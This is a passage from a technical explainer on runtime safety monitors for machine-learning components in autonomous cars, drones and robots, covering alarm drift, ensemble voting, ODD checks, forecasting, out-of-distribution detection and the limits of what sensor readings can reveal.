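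The table also shows that at least 38.65% of runs in the third scenario had a needless alarm, which is just over half of the runs with an alarm. Without a monitor, 35.48% of runs ended in a collision, so at most that share needed an alarm, but the final monitor raised one in 74.13%. Subtracting the same two figures for the second scenario gives a minimum of only 1.75%.

Cluitmans obtained these figures on the runs that had trained the first monitor, and those runs stayed in the data throughout, so the figures do not serve as a conformance test. Performance on new scenes could be worse.

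He also reports a "late alarm" rate, which equals the collision rate in all three scenarios. He counts an alarm as late if a collision occurs and the monitor had raised no alarm ten steps (one second) earlier, so the rate includes collisions with no alarm at all. The equal rates show that braking worked whenever the monitor gave a full second of warning, and that the collisions that did occur were failures of prediction.

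### Why refinement can drift towards constant alarms

Cluitmans attributes the third result to overfitting, meaning the tree fitted peculiarities of the violations in its training data. The tree did almost double in size over the 50 rounds, from 213 nodes. But the loop can also push a monitor towards constant alarms, because some mistakes are easier to collect than others.

A false alarm is harder to recognise than a missed exit, because a missed exit ends in a crash, while braking after an alarm hides whether the car would have crashed. Cluitmans says his loop adds both kinds of counterexample, although he had no way to check for false alarms. If the loop treats every alarm without a crash as false, it teaches the monitor to ignore real danger. If it leaves these cases out, only missed exits enter the data. The rising alarm rate fits the second possibility better, though it is unclear from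 the thesis which one applied.

Adding only a monitor's mistakes to its data can change its verdict even when the risk stays the same. Suppose one end point of a tree contains 1,000 windows, of which 100 led to a violation, and no available question can separate them further. Most were safe, so the monitor raises no alarm there. In each later round, another 1,000 such windows occur, and the monitor misses 100 violations. The loop adds those 100 windows to the data and leaves out the 900 that the monitor classified correctly. After nine rounds, the data contains 900 safe windows and 1,000 that led to a violation, so the verdict changes to "alarm". The real risk is still 10%, so nine out of ten new alarms are false. If the car brakes at every alarm, no later run will reveal this, and the verdict never changes back.

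Collecting the false alarms as well would help, but it would not make the monitor's output stable. In the first round after the change, the loop would add 900 false alarms, making safe windows the majority again, and the monitor would raise no alarms for another nine rounds. Its final behaviour would depend on the round in which the engineer stopped. Adding all the new windows, including the ones the monitor classified correctly, avoids this because it keeps the share of violations at 10%. The engineer can then decide explicitly whether a 10% risk deserves an alarm, which a later section discusses.

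Under the strict definition of the ODD, which does not depend on frequency, it does deserve one. A loop that drifts towards constant alarms may therefore be learning the strict definition quite accurately, from readings that cannot distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. A simpler tree or more data may cure overfitting, but neither helps when safe and dangerous runs produce the same readings.

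In a simulator, an engineer can recognise false alarms fairly easily by giving each run its own random seed and simulating it twice, with and without the monitor. The two versions are identical until the first alarm, and the version without the monitor then shows whether a violation would have followed. Cluitmans could set the seed only once for a whole series of runs, so when an alarm stopped a car early, the simulator used fewer random numbers and every later run came out differently.

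The version with the monitor is still worth running because the fallback can bring the system into situations it would not reach alone, such as when TaxiNet regained control from the stand-in pilot. A monitor trained only on uninterrupted runs may have had few examples of such situations.

A related experiment also shows the danger of concentrating on errors. Boosting, a standard technique, trains a series of models, each giving extra weight to the examples its predecessors got wrong. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used it to train 15 steering networks for lane keeping. The first network was accurate, so the other 14 concentrated on the few images it had handled badly and overfitted to them. When the system combined all 15 outputs, the 14 poor networks outweighed the good one. Smaller networks, which the researchers expected to overfit less, had the same problem. The experiment tested controllers,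 but a monitor that trains mostly on its predecessors' mistakes runs a similar risk.

### Voting among several monitors

Even a sound training procedure sometimes produces a bad monitor because of an unlucky sample of runs. Training several monitors and combining their outputs can reduce this risk. Cluitmans describes a 2023 study in which Hazem Torfah and others generated an ensemble of decision trees and combined them either by majority vote or with a multi-armed bandit, a method that chooses the option with the least risk.

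Their theoretical bound on the ensemble's risk of misclassification is proportional to the risk of the individual monitors and falls exponentially with the number of monitors.

The textbook case shows why voting can work so well. Suppose 11 monitors are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least six of them are wrong at once:

> P(majority wrong) = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.012

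Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k monitors are wrong. Eleven mediocre monitors together are wrong about 1.2% of the time.

How much a majority vote helps depends on how independent the monitors' errors are. If 11 identical monitors are each wrong 20% of the time, they are always wrong together, and their majority is also wrong 20% of the time. Monitors trained in one simulator make errors that are only partly independent. If the simulator renders fog too thinly, every monitor learns from fog that is too thin. If the developers never simulated snow, none of the monitors was trained on it. The monitors also usually receive the same readings, so in the toy example no vote among them could distinguish run B from run C. Giving each tree a different random sample of runs makes only the errors caused by random sampling independent.

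Even a small shared weakness makes a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose that all 11 monitors are wrong on the same 5% of windows and err independently on about 15.8% of the rest, so that each is wrong on 20% of windows overall. The majority is then wrong about 5.3% of the time, more than four times as often as if all the errors were independent. Adding more monitors brings this closer to 5% but never below it. To reduce the shared errors, the developers would have to vary what the monitors have in common, for example by using a second simulator or giving some of them different sensors.

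A vote also gives a monitor the same weight in rain and sunshine, even if it is excellent in rain and poor in sunshine. A bandit method can learn from experience which option works best. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to find the best of several machines by playing them, and each play reveals only the chosen machine's result. In a contextual bandit, the best choice can depend on the circumstances, such as the weather.

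### Choosing a controller instead of stopping

The monitor of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues learns which controller to use by treating the choice as a contextual bandit problem. In one example run on a wet road at noon, it used one controller network while behind another car, switched to a second at an intersection, and settled on a third after the car ahead had disappeared.

For each controller c, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation in context ξ, a list of numbers that describe the conditions:

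> P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The vector θ_c contains one weight for each feature of the context, so θ_c · ξ is a weighted sum, and σ converts it into a number between 0 and 1. Learning consists of finding the weights. The learner first runs every controller once in a random context. After that, each round has three steps:

1. Choose the pair of context and controller whose outcome is most uncertain.
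2. Simulate the pair and record whether a violation occurred.
3. Update that controller's weights to fit all its results so far.

In practice, the researchers retrained the monitor only every 25 rounds. Uncertainty replaces the counterexamples in the refinement loop, so the learner searches for cases where it might be wrong without waiting for an error.

The uncertainty measure is large for contexts unlike those in which the controller has already run. The researchers write that uncertainty is associated with high curvature in the function that the learner fits, but their formula uses the inverse of the curvature. Uncertainty is therefore high where the curvature is low, because past runs provide little information about the weights there.

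The method has a mathematical guarantee in terms of regret. For a given context, regret is the difference between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best available one. The theorem bounds the largest regret over all contexts after T rounds:

> regret ≤ constant × log(T) / √T

The bound shrinks slowly, taking about 6,500 rounds to fall to half its value at 1,000. Its constant grows with the number of controllers and context features, and as the violation probabilities allowed by the model approach 0 or 1. If the lowest of these probabilities is 0.1% instead of 1%, the bound becomes roughly three times weaker. The bound is therefore least informative for the most desirable controllers, those that hardly ever fail.

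The theorem also assumes that the true violation probabilities follow the logistic formula above. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues reply that a neural network could first transform the context into features for which the formula holds more closely. That is reasonable, but somebody would still have to show that the formula fits those features better.

More importantly, regret compares the monitor only with the best controller available. If every controller fails in snow, a monitor that picks the least bad one has no regret even though the car leaves the road, so safety in the worst contexts has to come from the fallback. The phrase "theoretical safety guarantees" in the paper's abstract somewhat overstates a theorem about choosing well among the available controllers.

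The researchers ran their two driving scenarios in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and divided the possible conditions into 140 contexts for lane keeping and 700 for the harder scenario. They compared their monitor with two ways of combining the outputs of 15 controllers: a weighted average with fixed weights, and a mixture of experts, in which a neural network adjusts the weights to the context.

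The monitor did best when each controller specialized in one context and the controllers together covered every context in the test. Averaging broke the specification in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the runs in the harder scenario, since most of the specialists were outside their own context at any given moment. Selecting one controller raised the share of safe runs by around 30% even without the fallback. With the fallback, and with up to 30% unnecessary switches to it allowed, the share reached 80% for lane keeping and 70% in the harder scenario.

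The advantage was less clear elsewhere. When the specialists did not cover all the contexts, every method broke the specification in more than half of the runs. Without the fallback, the monitor was slightly worse than the mixture of experts at lane keeping and equally good in the harder scenario. It moved ahead once the researchers let it use the fallback, with 5% unnecessary switches. The two rival methods had no fallback, so this part of the comparison is better evidence for the value of a fallback than for the value of selecting by context.

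In the last setting, all the controllers had trained on the full range of contexts. For lane keeping, averaging was slightly better than the monitor without its fallback, presumably because there were few differences between the controllers to exploit. In the harder scenario, after the researchers retrained the controllers on more data, the monitor beat both alternatives.

A larger set of controllers also reduced false alarms. For lane keeping, going from 1 controller to 15 raised the share of safe runs by only 3%, but the monitor made far fewer unnecessary switches to the fallback at the same confidence threshold. With more controllers to choose from, it more often found one that it rated as safe enough.

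The choice of controller depends on how well the readings describe the context. In a preliminary test with four specialist controllers, one had trained in heavy rain at noon and another in heavy rain at sunset. The monitors often confused the two, and their chance of picking the expected controller varied between 50% and 100%. This confusion did little harm because both controllers drove about equally well in either kind of rain.

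## What other ways are there to predict an exit?

The monitors in the last two sections learn from simulated failures, so they need a simulator in which the system fails for the same reasons it does in reality. Engineers who lack one can use methods that don't need recorded failures to learn from. They can compare the sensor readings with the written ODD, forecast the vehicle's next states and check them against the specification, or measure how unfamiliar the inputs are.

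### Checking the written conditions

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) checks written conditions with RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of sensor readings. Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis written at DLR, explains its three main elements. Input streams carry the readings, output streams hold values computed from them, and triggers send a message when a condition becomes true. For a lane keeper whose ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres, a specification modelled on Schirmer's altitude examples could look like this:

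```
input visibility: Float32
output low := if visibility >= 200.0 then 0
              else low.offset(by: -1, or: 0) + 1
trigger low > 10 "Visibility below 200 m"
```

The output stream `low` counts consecutive readings below the limit. The expression `low.offset(by: -1, or: 0)` fetches the previous count, or 0 if there is none. The trigger sends its message at the eleventh low reading in a row, so a brief sensor glitch causes no alarm. RTLola's tools can also analyse a specification before the monitor runs. For a geofence monitor, which checks that a drone stays inside a permitted area, this analysis gave guaranteed limits on running time and memory.

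Engineers do not have to write every trigger themselves. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, generate them from a model of the ODD:

1. An engineer draws a tree of conditions in a graphical editor, with branches for the environment, for fixed objects such as landing pads, and for moving ones such as the drone.
2. The engineer enters limits for each condition. One example is a drone with a neural network that looks for people at a landing site. The drone must fly at 20 to 50 metres and at most 10 metres per second, with no more than 10 degrees of pitch or roll, because the network's training images came from that range.
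3. The editor exports the tree as a text file, which can also contain warning limits, such as 25 and 45 metres for the altitude.
4. A script converts each limit into an RTLola trigger.
5. The engineer matches each condition by hand with the name of a reading in the flight log.

It is easy to make a mistake in the last step. The ODD gives the altitude in metres above the ground, while the drone's log gives it in millimetres above sea level. The published triggers compare the altitude with 200 and 230. These values are correct if the ground is about 180 metres above sea level and someone converts the readings to metres. If the readings were left in millimetres, the upper trigger would go off throughout the flight.

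Torens and colleagues ran the generated monitors on logs from real drone flights and from a simulated airliner whose autopilot they had steered outside the limits. The monitors reported the violations, which shows that the conversion works, but not whether the limits are in the right place.

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that a network detects people less reliably outside its operating limits. In a flight test, a drone stood in for an air taxi, and mannequins stood in for people on the landing site. The researchers flew twelve times, sometimes well outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. They labelled 587 randomly chosen images. Across all of these, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct.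 In the images taken within the limits, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

The limits clearly separate easy images from hard ones, but some of the flights outside them were so extreme that the results are weak evidence of accuracy near the boundary. Within the limits, the network still missed about one mannequin in eight, and a monitor that checks the written conditions gives no alarm for those misses. The researchers had not connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the test did not show whether an alarm would have prevented a dangerous landing.

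Some conditions are easy to write down but hard to measure. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give cloudiness and "urban environment" as examples, and note that a sensor may not be able to distinguish cobblestones from concrete. One remedy is to define a condition by quantities that sensors can measure, such as droplet size and rain rate for "light rain". They conclude that if no suitable sensor exists, or if it fails, nobody can establish whether the system is inside its ODD, so the machine-learning component is not safe to use. This position is consistent, but it means that the failure of a single sensor, such as a rain gauge, is enough to ground the aircraft.

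### Forecasting the next states

A limit check tests only the current state. Adding a warning limit at 45 metres gives a little notice, as a drone climbing at 2.5 metres per second would take two more seconds to reach the 50-metre limit. But the same warning also sounds for a drone that is hovering at 46 metres and in no danger of going higher. A forecasting monitor accounts for motion by using recent states to predict the next d steps. It then calculates the margin by which the predicted run meets the specification, and raises an alarm if that margin is too small.

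The margin is the robustness ρ, which an earlier section used to score finished simulations. For a rule in temporal logic, one builds it up from the parts of the rule. Schirmer gives the standard definitions for Signal Temporal Logic:

| Part of the rule | Margin ρ |
|---|---|
| a basic condition, such as "the offset is at most 2.5 metres" | 2.5 − offset |
| not A | the margin of A with its sign reversed |
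| A and B | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | the larger of the two margins |
| always A, during an interval | the smallest margin of A in the interval |
| at some point A, during an interval | the largest margin of A in the interval |

A run satisfies the rule if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Schirmer counts a margin of exactly zero as satisfied, but this cannot be right for every rule, because if A has margin zero, so does "not A", and they cannot both be true. To be safe, a monitor should treat zero as a violation.

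As an example, take a shortened version of the rule for the taxiing aircraft, in which the offset must not exceed 2.5 metres for more than two steps in a row. In other words, any three consecutive steps must include at least one within the limit. Suppose that the monitor predicts these offsets:

| Predicted step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset in metres | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
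| 2.5 − offset | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The largest margin is 0.3 metres in steps 1 to 3, 0.1 metres in steps 2 to 4, and 0.5 metres in steps 3 to 5. The forecast satisfies the rule by the smallest of these, 0.1 metres. Under the simpler rule "always stay within 2.5 metres", the same forecast would have a margin of −0.6 metres.

Whether 10 centimetres is enough depends on how accurate the forecast is. If every predicted offset is within e metres of the true one, the margin is also within e metres of its true value, because taking the smallest or largest of several numbers does not magnify their errors. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the predicted margin is below e will therefore catch every violation within the horizon. With e = 0.3, it would raise an alarm in this example. Engineers can estimate e from past forecasts by conformal calibration, a statistical method that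 a later section covers.

The toy lane keeper shows what a forecast can add. In the first section, no monitor could distinguish run B from run C, because both gave the readings "clear, fog, fog". Suppose the car can also measure its offset, and the monitor assumes the drift will continue at its latest rate. In run C, the offset goes from 0.6 to 1.7 metres between steps two and three, so the monitor predicts 2.8 for step four. The predicted margin is −0.3, so the monitor raises an alarm one step before the real offset reaches 2.9. In run B, the offset goes from 0.4 to 0.9, so the monitor predicts 1.4 and raises no alarm.

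With a horizon of two steps, the same monitor would have had to raise the alarm at step two of run C. By then the offset had gone from 0.2 to 0.6 metres, so the monitor would have predicted 1.0 and 1.4 metres and missed the exit, because the drift sped up afterwards and a straight-line forecast does not account for that. The error also grows with the square of the time. If a car accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared, a forecast that ignores the acceleration is wrong by half a metre after one second, but by more than 9 metres after the 4.3 seconds required in the first section's braking example. A better forecast would have to predict how the neural network will steer, which is difficult when the network is a black box.

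A more basic problem, which also affected the counter in the first section, is that the only offset available on board may be the network's own estimate. If this estimate stays near 0.3 metres while the car drifts in the fog, the predicted margin stays large until the car leaves the lane. Forecasting suits a black-box component only if another sensor measures the quantities in the specification.

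A drone near a geofence meets this condition because GPS measures its position. The geofence monitor in Schirmer's thesis extends a line through the drone's last two positions to find where it crosses the fence, and can use the drone's speed to estimate the time until it reaches that point. DLR has tested this estimate in flight.

Schirmer also simulated what happens after an unmanned aircraft has crossed the fence and the monitor has ended its flight. Fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes had a buffer zone of 400 metres to land in, and always came down inside it. Gyrocopters, which cut their engines and spiral down, had 1,200 metres, but some landed beyond the buffer in a strong breeze of 12.4 metres per second. The width of a buffer is itself a forecast, made once at the design stage, and Schirmer says whoever set the gyrocopters' buffer probably underestimated the wind.

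### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

On the last of the DLR flights, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens, which blurred the images. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so it was within the ODD's written limits on height, speed and camera angle, and a forecast of its path would have been accurate. The ODD did not rule out tape on the lens, and no list can cover every such fault.

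A novelty detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and raises an alarm when a new one is too different, so it does not need a list of faults. Torens, Jünger and colleagues reduce each image to four numbers: its brightness, its colour saturation, its entropy (roughly, how varied its grey levels are) and the share of its pixels that lie on edges. They fit a distribution to each number over the training images and flag values at the extremes. On the flight with the tape, the first three numbers looked normal, but the share of edge pixels never rose above 0.01. In the other flights it never fell below 0.1, so any threshold in between would have separated the two groups. This result covers a single fault, which the researchers chose themselves.

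An autoencoder can learn a more general measure. This is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from the code. Developers train it on ordinary images until the reconstructions are close to the originals. Because the code is short, the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in those images, such as a grey road with white lines, and it usually does badly on images that lack them. The alarm score is the reconstruction error:

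> e(x) = (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the image, x̂ᵢ is its value in the reconstruction, and n is the number of pixels. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, such as one that only 1% of ordinary images exceed. At ten images per second, that threshold would still produce a false alarm about every ten seconds, so smoothing the score over an observation window helps. SelfOracle, which Stocco and colleagues introduced in 2020, was an early system that used autoencoders to predict the misbehaviour of self-driving cars in simulation.

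The score has no prediction horizon. It can still give advance warning, because fog may make the images unfamiliar before the car has drifted far, but the method does not determine how long before.

An autoencoder reads only the camera images, so it does not need access to the internals of the network it protects. But whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the network's training data. These are unavailable for a black box, so the developers have to train the autoencoder on their own recordings. If the recordings include fog and the network's training data did not, the monitor will raise no alarm on foggy images because they resemble the recordings.

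Many other detectors read the network's internals, so they do not work on a black box. Cheng and colleagues describe one that records which neurons in a layer are active for each training image as a string of ones and zeros. The detector flags a new image if its string does not match any stored string, or is not even close to one.

A network's stated confidence can be badly misleading, though it may be an easier signal to use because some black boxes report it. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then showed one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of these, the network assigned one digit a probability above 95%.

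Robots need detectors that look at more than one image. If a robot arm closes its gripper just beside a cup and carries on, each image may look ordinary even though the sequence of observations and actions doesn't match any successful run. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a detector for robot arms that have learned a task by imitating demonstrations. It treats failure detection as a search for OOD sequences and trains only on successful runs, which is useful because no one could collect examples of every way a robot arm can fail. According to the paper, FAIL-Detect is faster and more accurate than the best earlier detectors. It still has the usual weakness that it may mistake an unusual success for a failure. Such detectors work on a black box only if they use the recorded observations and actions rather than features from inside the program that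 controls the robot.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An engineer wants to know when a network is wrong, but a novelty detector only flags unfamiliar inputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a poor substitute. The paper defines a network's model scope as the set of inputs the network handles correctly. A detector can raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar image that the network handles well, and it can miss an error on a familiar one. Model scope also depends on the network, so replacing the network with another trained on the same data changes the errors but not which inputs are out-of-distribution.

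They add that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. In one of their examples, brightening the test images lowered a network's accuracy by about 13%, but the network was still right more than 80% of the time. Someone has to choose whether such images count as OOD, but anyone with labelled images can check whether the network's answers are correct.

Guérin and colleagues tested this argument by simulating a perfect OOD detector. They ran two types of image classifier on 27 test sets that mixed familiar and unfamiliar images. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could count how many of the classifiers' errors a perfect detector would catch. The detector should do best on images of things for which the classifier has no category, because the classifier always gets those wrong. Even there, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments. It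 missed more when the unfamiliar images were distorted versions of ordinary ones or had been deliberately altered to fool the classifier.

The 7% figure probably makes OOD detection look better than it is, because it depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all unfamiliar ones. With 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 10,500 errors, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of them. If only 100 of the images are unfamiliar and the number of familiar ones stays the same, it makes 600 errors, and the same detector catches 17%. Ordinary driving is presumably closer to the second case.

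Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that ranking them by errors caught gave a different order from ranking them by unfamiliar images caught. They conclude that researchers should judge every monitor by the errors it catches. They also recommend teaching a monitor what is normal using only the training images that the network gets right. For one simple detector, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in how often its alarms were right.

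The argument is convincing, but novelty detection is still useful. Nobody can count a network's errors in conditions that nobody has recorded, so an unfamiliar input may be the only warning there. Network errors are also an imperfect proxy for exits, because a car can recover from one bad estimate. Monitors trained on simulated violations don't need novelty or network errors as proxies.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

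In April 2026, Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, compared three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true one was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

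The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation against written limits, such as a distance of at most 3 nautical miles. The ODD also required clear daylight and an unobstructed view of the runway, but the monitor could not check the weather because the dataset had no information about it. The OOD monitor used the same four image properties as the DLR drone. The third monitor looked for signs of model errors, an approach Dario and colleagues call out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitoring. It compared values from the network's last layer before the output with those recorded for correct detections. It needs access to these internal values, so it would not work on a black box.

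Each monitor either accepted or rejected an image. Dario and colleagues measured the results as shares of all the images:

- The safety gain is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected.
- The residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor accepted.
- The availability cost is the share that the network got right and the monitor rejected.

The last column of the table follows from the other three and gives the network's error rate on the images that the monitors let through.

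| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
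| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, about twice as many as any one of them alone. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the individual gains. But 31% of all the images were usable ones that the monitors rejected, which the researchers consider too high for a safety-critical system.

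The results look worse when compared with rejecting images at random. The three monitors together rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 40.8% of the errors. The ODD monitor alone rejected 20.5% of the images and caught 22.8% of the errors, and the OOD monitor rejected 19.1% and caught 20.3%, so both barely beat chance. Only the OMS monitor did clearly better, rejecting 10.6% of the images and catching 19.8% of the errors. Adding the other two to it meant discarding nearly four times as many images, but lowered the error rate on the remaining images only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

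This is partly a result of the test. All the images were synthetic and free of bad weather, so there was little reason to expect brightness or saturation to be related to the errors. An ODD monitor is also meant to enforce the agreed limits, whether or not the network fails outside them. Each monitor judged one image at a time, so the experiment shows how well they recognise errors as they happen, not how well they predict an exit several steps ahead.

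In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues added excess brightness, two kinds of blur, fog or noise to the test images, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor cannot detect these changes because the aircraft's position stays the same. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught only about 6% of the errors. The OOD monitor also rejected almost every image with the weakest noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such faults are rare, and rejecting the images is probably the right response when a camera has started to fail.

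The OOD monitor was much less reliable with frosted-glass blur. Medium-strength blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 38.6%, but the monitor caught only 16% of the errors. Adding the OMS monitor raised that share to 29%.

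## What can observations not reveal?

Measuring more image properties might have revealed the frosted-glass blur, but some dangers do not change any of the readings. Suppose a car approaches a bend on a cold, clear morning. The camera shows dark asphalt, the thermometer reads 1 °C, and the wheels grip. On most such mornings the road is dry and the car takes the bend safely. On a few, the bend has a film of black ice, which is transparent and looks like bare asphalt, and the car slides out of its lane. If the readings before the bend are identical, a monitor must warn on both kinds of morning or on neither, so it will be wrong on one of them.

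### The lowest possible error rate

For an observation window w, let η(w) (the Greek letter eta) be the probability that a violation follows within the prediction horizon:

> η(w) = P(violation within d steps | w)

If the monitor raises an alarm at w, it is wrong with probability 1 − η(w). If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability η(w). Choosing at random gives an error rate somewhere between the two, so the best it can do is the smaller one. Averaging over all windows, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the lowest error rate that any monitor can reach with those readings:

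> error floor = average of min(η(w), 1 − η(w))

Statisticians call this the Bayes error rate.

If the car slides on one in ten of these mornings, η is 0.1. A monitor that stays silent misses an exit on 10% of them, and one that raises an alarm is wrong on the other 90%. Staying silent therefore gives the lowest possible error rate for this window, 10%. But the error rate alone is a poor goal, because it gives needless braking the same weight as a car in a ditch. A later section covers how to weigh the two errors, though no weighting can make the monitor brake only on the icy mornings.

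More training data does not make the icy mornings look different from the dry ones either. It does improve the estimate of η, which makes it easier to decide whether to raise an alarm for the window. After 100 recorded mornings, a developer might estimate η at anything from 4% to 16%, and after 10,000, at between 9.4% and 10.6%.

A more informative sensor can lower the floor. Out of 1,000 such mornings, the car would slide on 100. Suppose an infrared sensor that measures the road surface flags 120 mornings, including 90 of those 100. A monitor that raises an alarm at every flag gives 30 false alarms and misses 10 slides, so the floor falls from 10% to 4%. A weaker signal may not lower the floor. If a better thermometer picks out 300 mornings that include 98 of the 100 slides, the risk in that group is only 33%, and never raising an alarm still makes the fewest errors. The thermometer is useful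 anyway, because an alarm on those 300 mornings would catch nearly every slide.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports both kinds of problem with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and had to avoid a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only camera images estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A second model, which also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper, made this mistake only once.

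In the other task, the arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72 °C. The safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions, failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials with only an ordinary camera, and in none when an infrared camera was added.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much each sensor reveals. If Y is the safety label (safe or unsafe), X is the observation, and H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then the share of the uncertainty that X removes is:

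> (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

For the wax, this share was 22% with the ordinary camera and 80% with the infrared one. Plain accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because most moments in the data were safe and a classifier could score well by rarely predicting danger. The 22% is a lower bound because the simple classifier used to estimate it may have missed something in the images.

For the rice, the ordinary camera removed 96% of the uncertainty about the label. That label described the present, and the camera clearly shows rice on the plate once it has spilled, so the 96% does not measure how well the camera predicts a spill. A developer who uses this measure for a predictive monitor should take the label from d steps later.

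### Why extra readings can make a monitor worse

Adding a signal or lengthening the window cannot raise the lowest error a monitor could achieve, because the monitor could ignore the extra readings. However, a trained monitor must learn from limited data which readings to ignore.

Suppose that η is 0.1 for every window and that a simple learner stores one verdict per distinct window, according to what usually followed. With plenty of examples of each window, it stays silent and is wrong 10% of the time. Now the developers add several irrelevant readings, and the windows become so varied that each occurs only once in the training data. The stored verdict then copies a single outcome. In 10% of cases it is an alarm, which is wrong 90% of the time, and in the other 90% it is silence, which is wrong 10% of the time:

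> 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The error rate has almost doubled even though the monitor receives more information. Decision trees and neural networks generalise across similar windows, so the effect on them is usually milder.

Compressing the readings reduces this problem but may discard what matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this with a ball in a maze. A block at a random position appears in the camera images but not in the ball's measured position and velocity. The study compares three compressed representations of these inputs and counts how often a safe movement falls into the same small region as a dangerous one. Almost every safe movement did so in a representation made for planning and in another that the researchers trained jointly. Fewer than half did so in a third representation, made for safety, because it retained the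 block.

A filter that cannot separate safe actions from dangerous ones has to block both. At one setting, the filter with the safety representation blocked about half as many safe actions as each of the other two. It also blocked the fewest at every other setting except one, where all three were equal. All three used the same cameras, so the extra false alarms came from the compression, and a new sensor would not have been the right remedy.

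### Looking further ahead

Even complete knowledge of the present leaves the future uncertain. If a system has a 2% chance of a violation at every step, the chance of at least one violation within d steps is 1 − 0.98ᵈ. The lowest error rate any monitor can achieve is then 2% for one step, 18% for ten and almost 50% for 34. For 100 steps it falls to 13%, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would be right 87% of the time, though it would be useless. Over the horizons that people want for a safety monitor, a violation is normally less likely than not, so looking further ahead makes prediction harder.

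Udupa and Fu (2026), in *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring*, separate uncertainty about the future from uncertainty about the present. They simulated a robot that carries a chemical through a building while two other agents wander. Ten sensors each cover a few locations, and the monitor can query only one sensor at a time. A sensor fails to detect what is there 15% of the time.

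The researchers trained a neural network to choose the queries that leave the least uncertainty about a future failure. They compared it with random queries and with an "oracle" that receives the true positions without having to query for them. The scores below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none). Lower is better, and a monitor that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

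| Steps ahead | Random queries | Learned queries | True positions known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.058 |
| 15 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Given the true positions, a monitor scores more than seven times worse at 15 steps than at one step, and no sensor could improve that score. Its score is 92% lower than the random monitor's at one step, but only 44% lower at 15. Better sensors therefore help most with short warnings, and less with the long warnings that some fallbacks need.

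At every horizon, the learned queries closed about 70% to 75% of the gap between random queries and the oracle. But random queries are a weak comparison, and a simple rule, such as querying the sensor nearest to the robot's expected position, would have better tested whether the monitor needs a neural network to choose its queries.

### Tracking a hidden state

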